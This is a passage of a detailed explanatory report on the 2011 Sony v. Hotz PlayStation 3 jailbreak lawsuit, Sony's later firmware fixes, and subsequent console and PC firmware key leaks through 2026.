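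Kellar thought the real purpose of the case was to frighten other people. *Geohot Files Opposition to Sony Restraining Order* (Levytam, 2011) reproduced the opening of his reply, which described the suit as an attempt "to send a message" to anyone using Sony's hardware in ways the company disliked. Kellar also complained that Sony had given Hotz the papers only hours before the first scheduled hearing.

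Hotz quickly removed the keys and download links from his website. They were gone when one of Sony's lawyers, Bricker (2011), checked it on the evening of 11 January. Hotz then changed his mind and put them back. International Business Times reported that he pointed out the order was only a proposal and said he would comply if a judge signed it.

### Why California?

Hotz was 21 and lived in New Jersey, where he had done all his work on the console. A court can normally give orders only to people with some connection to its territory, so Sony had to find a link between Hotz and northern California.

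Sony cited several ties between Hotz and California. He had used PayPal, Twitter and YouTube, which all had headquarters there, and had interned at Google until 2008. Sony also claimed that he had accepted the PlayStation Network agreement, which requires users to settle disputes in California, citing as evidence an account called "Geo1Hotz".

Kellar pointed out that the account's owner had given an address in Rhode Island and a birth year of 1995, and Hotz swore that the account wasn't his. Kellar also noted that anybody could register a celebrity's name, and that there were presumably accounts called Barack Obama. Sony also claimed that Hotz must have accepted the agreement when he updated his console. But anyone could download version 3.55 from Sony's website without agreeing to anything, and the only contract that appeared during installation was with a different Sony company that wasn't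 a party to the case.

Sony's remaining link to California was Bushing, who it believed lived near San Francisco. Kellar objected that if this was enough, any plaintiff could sue in California by adding "Bushing" to the list of defendants.

Judge Susan Illston was sceptical that she had jurisdiction at the first hearing, on 14 January. If a PayPal account were enough, she said, "the entire universe is subject to my jurisdiction", according to The Register's *No court order against PlayStation hackers for now*. She did not grant the order Sony wanted that day.

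Thirteen days later, the judge found that Hotz had "purposefully directed his activities at the forum state", California, according to a passage of her ruling quoted by The Escapist. Unlike the argument about PayPal, this one depends on whom Hotz was targeting, and Sony Computer Entertainment America was a Californian company. The Register's *Court orders seizure of PS3 hacker's computers* noted that she didn't explain why she had changed her mind. She left Hotz free to challenge the finding later with more evidence.

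### The order to retrieve

GameSpot's *Sony gets impound order for PS3 hacker's computers* reported that the restraining order of 27 January followed Sony's draft with few changes. Illston found that Sony was likely to win under both the DMCA and the CFAA. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Sony Wins Restraining Order Against Geohot* (2011), she banned Hotz from bypassing the console's protections, distributing tools or information for doing so, and linking to websites that offered them. He also had to hand his computers and storage devices to Sony's lawyers within ten business days.

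The order also required Hotz to "retrieve" what he had already distributed. Techdirt's *The PS3 Hack Injunction Shows The Problems Of Judges Who Don't Understand* (2011) found this ridiculous. It also repeated Kellar's point that the code took up less than 100 kilobytes, while the equipment Hotz had to surrender held terabytes.

Hotz asked the judge to reconsider the order. His lawyer, Kellar (2011), told the court that it had granted the order without a hearing on its terms, and that Hotz would have to give up his devices on 10 February unless the court held one. The court held the hearing that day.

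Illston put the result in writing four days later in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2011). She turned the restraining order into a preliminary injunction that would last until the end of the case. Hotz no longer had to retrieve anything, and he now had to hand over only the storage devices that held the files, not his PlayStation 3 consoles. Sony was to have the relevant material removed and return the devices promptly.

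Documents give different dates for this injunction. Illston announced it on 10 February and issued her order on 14 February. The two sides then agreed on the wording and signed Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Re* (2011) on 17 February, and the court's copy is stamped 18 February. The final judgment gives 28 February, presumably because the clerk entered the agreed text separately in the court's records. The dates make no practical difference because the restraining order had bound Hotz since 27 January.

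Striking out the duty to retrieve mattered more. Illston's written order gives no reason for it, but the duty would have been hard for Hotz to carry out. A court can punish the person named in an injunction for disobeying it, and the injunction can also bind people who work with that person and know about the order. It doesn't bind a stranger in another country who downloaded the file on 8 January, and Hotz had no power over that stranger either. He could have asked people to delete their copies, but he didn't know who they all were and couldn't have checked whether they had.

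If the duty had stayed in the order, Hotz could not have complied with it. Without it, the injunction covered only things he could control, such as his website, his hard drives and his future work. Sony had asked the court to undo the hackers' breach of the PlayStation 3's security, but the most the court could do was stop Hotz from making it worse.

### Copies elsewhere

By then other people were already distributing the files. David Touretzky, a research professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had put up a mirror, a copy of Hotz's files on another website. As soon as the restraining order came out, Make's *Temporary Restraining Order Issued in Sony vs. Geohot* predicted that the order would only encourage everyone to share the code. It compared the situation to the film industry's fight a decade earlier against DeCSS, a small program that decrypted DVDs.

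Sony sent a DMCA takedown notice to a website that hosted source code based on Hotz's work, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Such a notice can get a file removed from one site, but someone has to find the file first, and another person can post it again the same day. The journal quoted the technology writer Ben Kuchera, who thought Sony could not cut off access to the code because it would always be "a Google search away."

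Sony itself published the key when an employee mistakenly repeated it on the company's Twitter account, International Business Times reported.

The same report described the limits of an American court order. Hours after Sony released a firmware update required for online play, a Canadian developer, Youness Alaoui, published a workaround. He said that publishing it was legal in Canada and that his code didn't allow pirated games to run. He released only the tools people needed to build the modified firmware themselves.

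### Two hard drives, a calculator and the visitors' addresses

Illston left the practical details to a magistrate judge, Joseph Spero. Sony and Hotz agreed to use The Intelligence Group, a neutral company in New Jersey, and Hotz delivered two hard drives and a calculator there. He had encrypted the drives and would not hand over the password.

In a joint letter in *Sony Computer Entertainment America LLC v. Hotz et al*, the two sides' lawyers, Gilliland and Kellar (2011), explained why they were stuck. The company that was to search Hotz's drives would not search the originals, because even opening files can change the evidence. It wanted to copy everything and search the copy. Sony asked for four copies of each drive, two with the data still encrypted and two without, and wanted the company to keep them until the end of the case. These copies would have included the few small files the company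 was supposed to take away from Hotz, along with everything else he had stored.

Hotz objected that this turned an order to hold his drives into a search of them. He offered to type in his password at the company's office and point out the files himself; otherwise, the company could keep the drives locked up. Sony found the fallback suspicious because he had earlier told the judge that he needed the drives for work.

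The company's examiner, a retired police captain named Michael Grennier, refused to work on Hotz's own computer. He had no reason to think Hotz was dishonest, but he had to allow for traps. On a training course, he had once altered a computer so that the command for copying a disk erased it instead. Sony Computer Entertainment America (2011) filed his statement after a hearing on 10 March, along with a draft order that mostly adopted the company's methods.

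Sony asked for records from Google, Twitter, YouTube, PayPal and Hotz's web host, partly to find others who were distributing the files. The records might also help Sony keep the case in California. If many of the people who downloaded the jailbreak lived there, Sony could argue that Hotz had caused harm in the state.

The Berkeley Technology Law Journal reported that on 3 March, Spero allowed Sony to seek the IP address of everyone who had visited the website since January 2009. An IP address identifies an internet connection and can often be traced to a household. The period began almost a year before Hotz announced that he was working on the PlayStation 3, so the records would have covered many people with no interest in the console, as well as those who had only read the page.

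The following week's draft order narrowed what PayPal would have to disclose to funds that had come to Hotz from California, and only Sony's lawyers could see the answer. Hotz would have to travel to California at Sony's expense to answer questions about jurisdiction, and Sony promised not to use his visit to serve legal papers on him.

### Anonymous, and a breach that came later

Sony's demand for visitors' data made it more unpopular than the lawsuit alone had. In early April, Anonymous, a loose collective of online activists, announced a campaign against Sony in retaliation. Its supporters made Sony's websites and the PlayStation Network slow or unavailable by flooding them with traffic. Anonymous soon suspended the attack on the network because it was hurting the players Anonymous claimed to be defending. Sony and Hotz said in PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011)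 that Hotz had nothing to do with the attacks.

People often confuse these attacks with a much more serious one later that month. Between 17 and 19 April, after the case had ended, intruders broke into the PlayStation Network's servers and stole personal details from about 77 million accounts. Sony shut the network down on 20 April and kept it offline for weeks. It later said it had found a file containing part of Anonymous's slogan on one of its servers, but the group denied responsibility, and nobody has publicly established who the intruders were. The console keys Hotz had published did not contain or unlock anyone's account details.

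### The settlement

Illston was due to hear Hotz's challenge to her jurisdiction on 8 April, but on 31 March Hotz met Sony's representatives and agreed to settle. Both sides had reasons to avoid the hearing. Sony might have had to start again in New Jersey, and Hotz faced a trip to California for questioning and an examination of his drives.

Sony and Hotz signed the final papers on 9 April and announced the settlement on 11 April. The lawyers also filed the judgment on 11 April, which JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz* gives as the date of the judgment. The court entered it on 12 April, according to Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Request for Order Releasing Security* (2011). In that request, Sony asked for the return of the $10,000 it had deposited in January in case the restraining order turned out to be unjustified.

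*Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2011) contains the public terms of the settlement. Hotz denied Sony's allegations and admitted nothing. Each side paid its own lawyers. The rest of the agreement is confidential, so the public doesn't know whether any money changed hands.

In return, Hotz accepted a permanent injunction that bars him from bypassing the security of any Sony- or PlayStation-branded product or service, including televisions and phones. It also bars him from distributing tools for doing so, knowingly linking to them, or helping anyone else. The judgment lists the signing keys and his three programs by name.

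Hotz must also obey the licence terms of every Sony product, "whether or not Hotz has accepted" them. In January he had argued that he never agreed to the PlayStation Network's terms, but under this clause that argument would no longer help him. Many of Sony's licences forbid taking a product apart to see how it works, so Hotz gave up things that other owners might lawfully do.

Sony can claim $10,000 from Hotz for each violation. If he distributes a file, every download counts as a separate violation, up to a cap of $250,000, or 25 downloads. Sony can instead go to court and prove its actual losses, which the cap doesn't limit.

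Sony dropped its claims against the remaining defendants on 11 April, in Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal* (2011). After three months of litigation, it had obtained no order against fail0verflow, whose members had discovered the mistake in Sony's signatures.

### Was it worth it for Sony?

Riley Russell, Sony's general counsel, said the company had sued to protect its intellectual property and customers, and believed the settlement achieved this. Hotz said he had never intended to make piracy easier and was happy the case was over.

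The settlement was valuable to Sony because Hotz could no longer write a jailbreak for any later Sony firmware or console without risking a large payment to the company. A trial might have produced a stronger judgment, but it would have taken much longer, and Sony might have lost on jurisdiction or on the CFAA.

The lawsuit's effect on other hackers is harder to judge. Fear of the law had already stopped fail0verflow from publishing its signing keys before Sony sued anyone, though it hadn't kept other people from calculating them. The lawsuit probably made Americans who used their real names more careful. Alaoui, in Canada, had less reason to worry, and the suit gave people like Touretzky a reason to publish files they might otherwise have ignored.

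The lawsuit didn't make the keys secret again, and a win for Sony couldn't have done so either. Unlike the sellers in the HDCP lawsuits, Hotz gave his files away, and anyone could distribute them in his place at no cost. The case also set no precedent, because it ended before Illston made any final ruling.

### Console modification under US law since 2011

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2010 the Librarian allowed people to jailbreak their phones to run lawfully obtained programs. Techdirt's *Sony Gets Restraining Order Against Guy Who Restored PS3 Feature Sony Deleted* argued that it made no sense to allow this on phones but not on consoles. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal suggested that the exemption might logically extend to consoles in future.

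The Librarian of Congress rejected an exemption for jailbreaking games consoles in 2012, after Sony and others opposed it. The current rules, which date from October 2024 and last until the next round in 2027, allow owners to jailbreak phones, tablets and smart televisions to run other software, but still not games consoles.

Narrower exemptions let owners get round a console's protection to repair or replace its disc drive, provided they restore the protection afterwards. Libraries, archives and museums may get round it to preserve games. Researchers may also test the security of devices they have lawfully acquired, under conditions meant to prevent piracy.

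None of these exemptions covers trafficking in circumvention tools, because the Librarian of Congress has no power to permit it. An owner who may lawfully open a console to replace its disc drive therefore still has to find or make the tool. Anyone in the United States who published a tool like Hotz's would face the same DMCA claim that Sony brought in 2011.

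## What Sony could and could not repair on the PlayStation 3, 2011 to today

In January 2011 many people thought the PlayStation 3 was beyond repair. Make's *PS3 Root Key Found* reposted an analysis by a Reddit user, defyallodds, who imagined Sony sending out an update with new keys, a list of approved old programs and a list of banned ones. Anyone with the metldr keys could decrypt the update, remove the checks, edit the lists, sign the result and install it. An owner who had already installed Sony's version could overwrite it with a hardware flasher, a device that rewrites the console's flash memory directly. On this view Sony's only fix was to change metldr, which it couldn't do on consoles it had already sold.

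The analysis contained one mistake, the assumption that the published keys also decrypted lv0, the program that runs just before metldr. Sony based its repair on the fact that those keys could not decrypt lv0.

### New keys, then a new place for the loaders

Sony's first response, firmware 3.56, came out in the last week of January, the same week as the restraining order against Hotz. It included new keys, and Sony had corrected the mistake in its signing program.

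Youness Alaoui unpacked firmware 3.56 within hours. Make's *New PS3 firmware hacked within hours…* (2011) reported that he had published its signing keys, but Softpedia's *PlayStation 3 Firmware 3.56 Already Hacked* called them decryption keys and said that a big hurdle remained. Softpedia was probably right, because somebody with the signing keys would soon have released a jailbreak, and on 6 March HITBSecNews' *New Exploit Discovered For PlayStation 3 Firmware 3.56* (2011) reported that there still wasn't one. The hacker Mathieu Hervais said he had found a usable bug but would never release it because of Sony's lawsuits, so the case against Hotz discouraged at least one person.

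Firmware 3.60 followed in March 2011. Sony advertised its online storage for saved games, but TechSpot's *PS3 firmware 3.60 adds cloud storage, blocks hackers* noted that the release notes didn't mention the more important change, which was to block hackers.

Before version 3.60, the flash memory held the loaders as separate files, which anyone with the metldr keys could decrypt or replace. In 3.60 Sony packed them inside lv0, according to PSDevWiki's *Boot Order*, a page of hobbyist technical documentation. The console's first loader, bootldr, decrypts and checks lv0 with its own keys, which nobody had published, so hackers couldn't reach the new loaders to decrypt them. They could still sign a homemade loader with the metldr key, but bootldr would reject any lv0 altered to include it.

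MCV's *PS3 patch "re-secures" console against piracy* said this meant the console no longer relied on the root key. MCV thought hackers would have to start again, which could take a while because the console had held out for almost four years the first time. Alaoui, quoted in Softpedia's *Hacker Says 3.60 Firmware Secures the PlayStation 3*, called it a possible "epic save", but he had only glanced at the update and warned that somebody might break it again from scratch.

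### The discs already sold

Sony protected new games by encrypting them with new keys that only updated firmware contained, so a console on old firmware couldn't read them. Discs already sold were a harder problem, because rejecting the exposed keys would have disabled those discs too.

However, Sony had records of what it had signed. It could put a hash of each old program in the firmware, and the console would then run a program signed with an old key only if its hash was on the list. The console would reject a forged program even with a valid signature, because its hash would not be listed.

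Such a list would be small. Sony Computer Entertainment America counted over 1,100 games in February 2012, and one 20-byte hash for each would take up about 22 kilobytes. Games often contain several programs and have patches, so a real list would be longer, but even 50,000 entries would fit in a megabyte. The list would also stop growing once Sony began signing everything with the new keys.

The evidence that Sony whitelisted content after firmware version 3.55 is thin. In *Rumour*, a security forum post, win7holic passed on a news report that later versions "whitelisted all content". GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* on the 2012 hack says instead that Sony blacklisted the signing algorithms used for fail0verflow's tools. PSDevWiki's account of the changes in 3.56 and 3.60 mentions neither.

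The two reports may describe the same check, since a rule that rejects everything signed with the old keys, apart from listed programs, could be described either way. Such a rule would also explain why owners could still play old discs on updated consoles but couldn't run unofficial programs signed with the same keys. A list of known programs is therefore the most likely explanation, though Sony doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

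### Which consoles Sony got back

The result depended on when Sony had built the console and what its owner had installed:

| Console | Position after firmware 3.60 |
|---|---|
| Older hardware, updated to 3.56 or later | Closed, unless the owner put old firmware back with a hardware flasher |
| Older hardware, kept on 3.55 or earlier | Open to modified firmware, but without online play or new games |
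| Later Slims (CECH-30xx) and the Super Slim | Closed, even to someone with a flasher and the leaked keys |

The flasher worked on older hardware because bootldr still accepted old copies of lv0, which Sony couldn't revoke. Sony could change the parts that no update could reach, but only in newly built consoles. PSDevWiki records that the factory fitted a new metldr with a different key. Newer consoles also check a second signature on lv0, which Sony made with a properly random number. Sony could therefore keep sending the same firmware to old and new consoles while checking it more strictly on the new ones.

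An owner who kept a console open gave up new games and online play. In autumn 2011, GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* on console piracy argued that Sony had won. It called the PlayStation 3 the most secure console on the market and said hackers couldn't make money from the newer decryption keys even if they extracted them.

In 2011, a USB dongle called TrueBlue let consoles on firmware 3.55 run new games. Its makers decrypted the games and signed them again with the old keys. Buyers had to install the makers' modified firmware, which worked only with the dongle plugged in. TrueBlue also showed that somebody could already decrypt Sony's latest updates and was keeping the method private.

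### The lv0 keys, October 2012

The method became public on 23 October 2012, when a group calling itself the Three Musketeers released the keys with which bootldr decrypts and checks lv0. According to GamesIndustry.biz, the group hadn't meant to publish them, but an associate appears to have sold its work. A Chinese group, BlueDisk-CFW, was planning to charge for a tool to bypass the console's firmware, and the Musketeers published the keys so that nobody would have to pay. Within days, others had released at least two modified versions of the firmware that ran pirated games.

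Hector Martin of fail0verflow confirmed that the keys were genuine by decrypting a copy of lv0 with them. In the comments on Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked* (2012), he wrote that somebody could have obtained them without stealing them, because Sony had repeated its random number when signing lv0 too. Another commenter suspected that an employee had leaked them, because Sony should have kept such an important signing key on a computer with no network connection.

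To calculate the signing key, an attacker first had to decrypt lv0's signatures, and the key for that was inside bootldr. Martin said bootldr had the same bug as metldr but was much harder to attack, because it runs as soon as the console starts, before an attacker controls any other software. His group, fail0verflow, knew of a way to attack it with a device that would restart the console over and over, each time supplying slightly different data in place of its flash memory, until bootldr happened to jump into the attacker's code. He expected this to take hours or days. The group never tried it after the lawsuit, and he presumed that somebody else had used this method or a similar one.

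The leak also exposed Sony's future updates. In 2012, an untouched console from 2006 could still install the latest firmware, version 4.30. That console could start only from its factory keys, so every update had to begin with something those keys could decrypt. Anyone else with the keys could decrypt it too, on an ordinary computer, and then decrypt each later stage to reach the newest game keys. Sony could add more layers of encryption, but it would have to include the means of removing them. PSDevWiki notes that hackers had already worked out how Sony scrambled the keys in its loaders.

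Sony could have avoided this only by abandoning the older consoles. Martin considered whether Sony would "brick them all", but no company would do that to tens of millions of customers to stop a minority from copying games.

### Reading an update and changing a console

Martin distinguished the chain of trust from what he called the chain of secrecy. Secrecy was permanently lost, because people could now read every past and future version of the firmware. But reading an update doesn't let anyone install an altered one. The lv0 signing key was useful only to someone who could write to the console's flash memory, which an updated console didn't allow without a flasher or a new bug. A reader of Hackaday's *LV0 encryption key cracks current and future PlayStation 3 firmware* (2012), citing the German news site heise, pointed out that even a flasher wasn't enough on the later models, because they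 check the second signature.

Most of the people who benefited already had an open console. They could now run a modified version of the latest firmware, which let them play new games and get back online. Chris Boyd, a researcher at the security company GFI Software, made much the same point in The Register's *'Regular' PS3 gamers who've cancelled credit cards?* (2012). He had already seen one person cancel a credit card, wrongly believing that hackers had broken into the PlayStation Network again.

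*PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony* (2012) reported that sources close to Sony weren't convinced this leak was more serious than earlier ones. Their doubts were reasonable as far as that year's sales were concerned, since GamesIndustry.biz thought the vast majority of consoles in use had newer firmware and couldn't run the hacked code. But Sony had no hidden keys left on the older hardware, so it couldn't repeat the fix it had made in firmware 3.60.

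### Keeping modified consoles offline

Sony still controlled its servers, so it could block consoles running old firmware and close players' accounts. Neither measure depends on a secret inside the console. In February 2011 Sony warned that anyone using circumvention devices or pirated software would permanently lose access to the PlayStation Network.

Working out whom to ban is hard because the server has to rely largely on what the console reports. Sony's firmware contained a passphrase that a console needed to connect. Hackers extracted it, and when Sony changed it, they extracted the new one. After October 2012, they could read any replacement as soon as Sony sent it out. Modified firmware can also report a false version number or the identifier of a console that Sony hasn't banned.

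Boyd expected that owners of hacked consoles could play online only until the next passphrase change, and thought a wave of cheating was unlikely. GamesIndustry.biz saw a greater risk of cheating, because pirated games run from a hard drive, where players can edit the files, for example to change a map in a shooting game. It concluded that game developers would have to add their own checks, as they already did on PCs.

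Microsoft banned people more aggressively, with mixed results. According to GamesIndustry.biz, pirates could still get onto Xbox Live fairly easily in 2012, and Microsoft reliably caught only those who played leaked games before their release date. In 2011, it had banned some innocent owners by mistake, and its support staff had told them to buy new consoles.

Sony doesn't seem to have published how many consoles or accounts it banned. A more recent guide on LBP Union, a fan site for the LittleBigPlanet games, explains how to connect with modified firmware older than version 4.92 by making the console report a newer version. Its writers hadn't heard of Sony punishing anyone for this. That evidence is purely anecdotal, and they may not hear about every ban, but it suggests that Sony now puts little effort into enforcement on the PlayStation 3.

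### How much did it cost Sony?

There seems to be no reliable count of modified consoles, pirated copies or lost sales, though there was a market for jailbreaking. Sony Computer Entertainment America told the US Copyright Office in 2012 that sellers were offering, for as little as $9.99, jailbreaks that worked only on consoles that hadn't been updated recently.

In the same filing, Sony supported its claim that the current firmware was secure by citing TorrentFreak's list of the most pirated games of 2011. The list left out the PlayStation 3 because people downloaded far fewer games for it than for the Wii, the Xbox or PCs. File size may explain some of the difference, since a PlayStation 3 disc can hold far more than a Wii or Xbox disc. Even so, this evidence of limited piracy fits poorly with Sony's argument that hacking had caused a significant rise in illegal copying.

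The Entertainment Software Association (2012), which represents the big games companies, argued that the vast majority of people who hack consoles do it for pirated content. Even if this is true, it says nothing about how many people hacked a PlayStation 3, or how many games they would otherwise have bought. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that the Copyright Office found the opponents' evidence compelling when it refused to allow console jailbreaking. But the office had to decide whether an exemption was justified, which didn't require an estimate of Sony's losses. (It published the refusal three days after the lv0 keys came out.)

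Console sales don't show how much the leak hurt Sony either. Sony had sold over 41 million PlayStation 3s by the time it sued Hotz and over 60 million by February 2012, so the leak didn't ruin the console. But pirates buy consoles too, and Sony makes much of its money from games. Nobody knows how many more games it would have sold without the leak.

### The PlayStation 3 in 2026

Martin had said that installing modified firmware on an up-to-date console would require either hardware or a new bug. In late 2017, a group called PS3Xploit released a tool that used a new bug, through the console's web browser, to rewrite its flash memory. Owners of older hardware could then install modified firmware without a flasher, even if they had accepted every update since 2011.

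Homebrew took longer to reach the later models. *PS3HEN along with an offline loader released* (2019) reported that their owners could now run it, including programs that play copied games. PS3HEN, a "homebrew enabler", takes control of GameOS through software bugs, and the owner must reactivate it after each restart. It doesn't forge Sony's second signature on lv0, which for about fifteen years has prevented the permanent modifications that older consoles allow.

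Sony still updates the console about once a year. *PlayStation 3 Update Illustrates the Paradox of Digital Ownership* (2026) reported that version 4.93, released on 18 March 2026, renewed the Blu-ray playback keys, which expire every 12 to 18 months. The update also disabled existing modifications until their developers adapted them. GameBrew's *HEN* lists a new version of the homebrew enabler dated 14 April 2026.

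### Was the leak irreversible?

The answer is different for each thing Sony was trying to control:

| What Sony wanted to control | Autumn 2011 | After October 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles sold before the leak | Regained if the owner had updated | Much the same | Lost to any owner who wants to modify one |
| New games | Mostly regained, until TrueBlue | Lost on modified consoles, kept on the rest | No longer matters much, as publishers have moved on |
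| Online play | Regained | Contested with each new passphrase | Modified consoles can connect |
| Secrecy of the keys | metldr's lost, bootldr's not yet public | Lost | Lost |

The January 2011 prediction was right about secrecy and right that Sony could never fully secure the old hardware against a determined owner, but wrong that Sony could do nothing. Most owners installed the updates because they wanted new games and online play, which gave Sony control of most consoles while it was still selling many games for them. Sony now has much less to offer in return for an update, and the main thing LBP Union's readers miss by staying on older firmware is the new Blu-ray keys.

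## Later failures of keys fixed in hardware, 2018–2026

On 31 December 2025, somebody published keys from the boot ROM of the PlayStation 5, which Sony had launched in 2020, almost ten years after the PlayStation 3's keys leaked. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reported that the PS5 Developer Wiki, a hobbyist site, had a complete list, including "keyseeds", the starting values from which a chip calculates its keys. Sony fixed these keys in the console's main chip at manufacture, so it can't change them on consoles it has sold.

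TechSpot linked the leak of the PS5 keys to two people known in console hacking, BrutalSam_ and Shadzey1. Neither seems to have explained publicly where the keys came from. Every PS5 needs them to start, so someone probably extracted them from a console rather than stealing them from Sony.

Much of the news coverage relied on a single article, *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026), which called the keys validated because X had removed BrutalSam_'s post and Shadzey1 had backed up the claim. Websites remove posts for many reasons, and even a removal prompted by a complaint doesn't prove that the keys are genuine. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* more carefully described the leak as alleged and noted that Sony had not commented. Sony doesn't seem to have confirmed or denied it since. The keys are probably genuine, because many capable people had a reason to test them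 and nobody seems to have shown that they are false. But this is weaker evidence than there was for the PlayStation 3 keys, which other people could recalculate.

### A key that can read but not sign

The CyberSec Guru also wrote that the keys would let somebody sign their own bootloader, the program that the boot ROM starts, and that the console would accept it. This is almost certainly wrong. Orland made a similar error in November 2021, when fail0verflow, the group that had found Sony's PlayStation 3 mistake, announced that it had the PS5's symmetric root keys. His article, *Hacking group says it has found encryption keys*, at first said that these keys could sign homebrew. He then corrected it to explain that signing needs a separate private key, which probably isn't on the console.

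Sony both encrypts and signs the bootloader. An attacker who reads every secret in the chip can decrypt it, change it and encrypt it again, but the console will still reject the modified version because the signature no longer matches.

Tom's Hardware and TechSpot instead reported that the console uses the leaked keys to check the bootloader. If they meant signature verification keys, the leak would matter even less, because those are safe to publish.

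Comparing the PS5's keys with the PlayStation 3's can mislead, even though both are called "root keys". Hackers could sign PlayStation 3 software only because Sony had repeated a random number in its signatures, and nobody seems to have found a similar mistake on the PS5.

Being able to read the code still helps attackers, because they can find exploitable bugs much faster. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2022), written after fail0verflow's announcement, explained that manufacturers encrypt firmware partly to hide its bugs. It estimated that the PS5's firmware, at about 1 GB, corresponds to 50 million lines of code, with roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines, which would make 50,000 vulnerabilities. The estimate is crude, since some of that gigabyte is presumably pictures and other data, and Keysight thought only a few of the bugs might be exploitable.

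In 2021, fail0verflow kept its keys private, which gave Sony some time. According to VGC's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone*, the group said that anyone who looked hard enough could get all the keys from software, even each console's unique root key. The keys from the 2025 leak are public, but they may be less useful than the headlines suggested. One console hacker complained that an attacker would also need either values stored in the chip's fuses, which Sony had scrambled, or a bug in the boot ROM. Getting either would take immense work.

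### The PS5 jailbreaks of 2026

The PS5 hacks that followed in 2026 relied on ordinary software bugs. In the spring, a developer released a version of Linux for the console. Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026) explained that the release used a hypervisor flaw in firmware 3.x and 4.x, which Sony had at least partly fixed in version 5.x in 2022. Linux therefore ran only on consoles that nobody had updated for about four years.

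A jailbreak called Relapse affected far more people. According to Antipov's *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* (2026), Nathan Fargo released it on 29 September for firmware 7.00 to 13.60. It combined a flaw in the console's browser engine with one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that it took less than a minute and let the console run pirated games, apparently including *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out two weeks earlier. Most of the consoles then in shops had firmware old enough for it to work.

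Sony had already fixed the kernel flaw in version 14.00, released shortly before Relapse. *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* (Frank, 2026) reports that Sony began requiring version 14.10 for online access in October. Owners had to choose between homebrew and online play, as PlayStation 3 owners had in 2011.

*Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) described a new hypervisor exploit for PS5 firmware version 13.60. On 19 October, the developer Gezine showed a hidden debugging menu on a console running version 14.10. Antipov cautioned that this wasn't a full jailbreak, because the hypervisor still protected the game files. By 3 December, Sony had released its fourth firmware update in six weeks (VGC, *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks*, 2026).

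Neither Antipov nor TechSpot mentioned the boot ROM keys in connection with Relapse. Somebody may have used the keys privately to look for bugs, but eleven months after the leak nobody seems to have released a jailbreak that depends on them. The PS5's chain of trust has so far survived the loss of its decryption keys, and Sony can still fix the software above it. (The PlayStation 3 is still losing secrets. PlayGround.ru's *Хакеры нашли ключ загрузчика PS3* reported in September 2026 that researchers had extracted another of its start-up keys, which might finally allow permanent modifications to the later models.)

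### Bugs in the boot ROM

A manufacturer can permanently lose control of a device even if its signing keys stay secret. In April 2018, the researcher Katherine Temkin published a flaw in the Nvidia Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. The boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without properly checking its length. An attacker could send too much data to overwrite the chip's memory and run their own code before the console had checked any signatures. Orland noted that several other groups, including fail0verflow, had found the same flaw.

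Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switches by then. Nvidia's chip could apply small corrections to its boot ROM, but it read them from fuses that only the factory could set. Nintendo therefore fixed the flaw in new consoles, starting in mid-2018, while earlier ones remained vulnerable. The flaw was more immediately useful to hackers than the PS5 leak because it let them run their own code instead of just reading Sony's.

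Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, lasted much longer. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quoted a report that a researcher named Gaasedelen had broken its boot ROM by disturbing the chip's voltage twice at precise moments. This allowed unsigned code to run at every level and gave access to the processor that decrypts games and firmware. Gaasedelen said Microsoft couldn't patch it. But the attack requires work on each console's hardware. The boot ROM had also held out for twelve years, which was probably long enough commercially, since by 2026 Microsoft had been selling a newer model for more than five years.

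### Firmware keys on personal computers

One company usually controls the whole chain of trust on a games console. A personal computer's chain involves a chip maker, a firmware supplier, a computer manufacturer and sometimes a contractor that builds the machine, so more people handle the keys.

Intel Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before it runs. The computer's manufacturer chooses the root key and burns a hash of the verification key into fuses in the chipset, where nobody can change it.

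In spring 2023, a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published the files it had stolen. Binarly, a firmware security company, found Boot Guard private keys for 116 MSI products among them, along with the keys that signed firmware updates for 57 products. Intel replied, correctly, that computer manufacturers generate Boot Guard keys and that the leak didn't include Intel's own signing keys, so computers whose manufacturers used other keys were safe. On affected MSI laptops, however, an attacker could use the leaked keys to sign firmware that Boot Guard would accept as MSI's.

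An attacker would still need a way to write to the laptop's firmware memory, either by opening the machine or by first taking control of its operating system. Malicious firmware installed this way would remain even after the owner reinstalled Windows.

A similar leak in 2025 came from Clevo, which builds laptops that other companies sell. Clevo had left Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package, and the affected firmware included versions for laptops sold as Gigabyte and XPG.

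PKfail, which Binarly announced in July 2024, involved the platform keys used by Secure Boot, which checks the program that starts the operating system. The platform key is at the top of Secure Boot's key hierarchy, and each manufacturer is supposed to generate its own. American Megatrends (AMI), a firmware supplier, provided a test key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name, and manufacturers including Acer, Dell and Gigabyte shipped products with test keys still installed. Somebody then published the private half of one test key on GitHub, protected only by a four-character password. Binarly found test keys in hundreds of products, in firmware dating back to 2012.

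Unlike a Boot Guard key, a platform key is stored in memory that a firmware update can rewrite, so the manufacturers could repair PKfail without replacing hardware. But each had to produce an update for every affected model, and owners had to install it. For a computer from 2012, the manufacturer had probably stopped producing updates years earlier.

### Attestation keys in data centres

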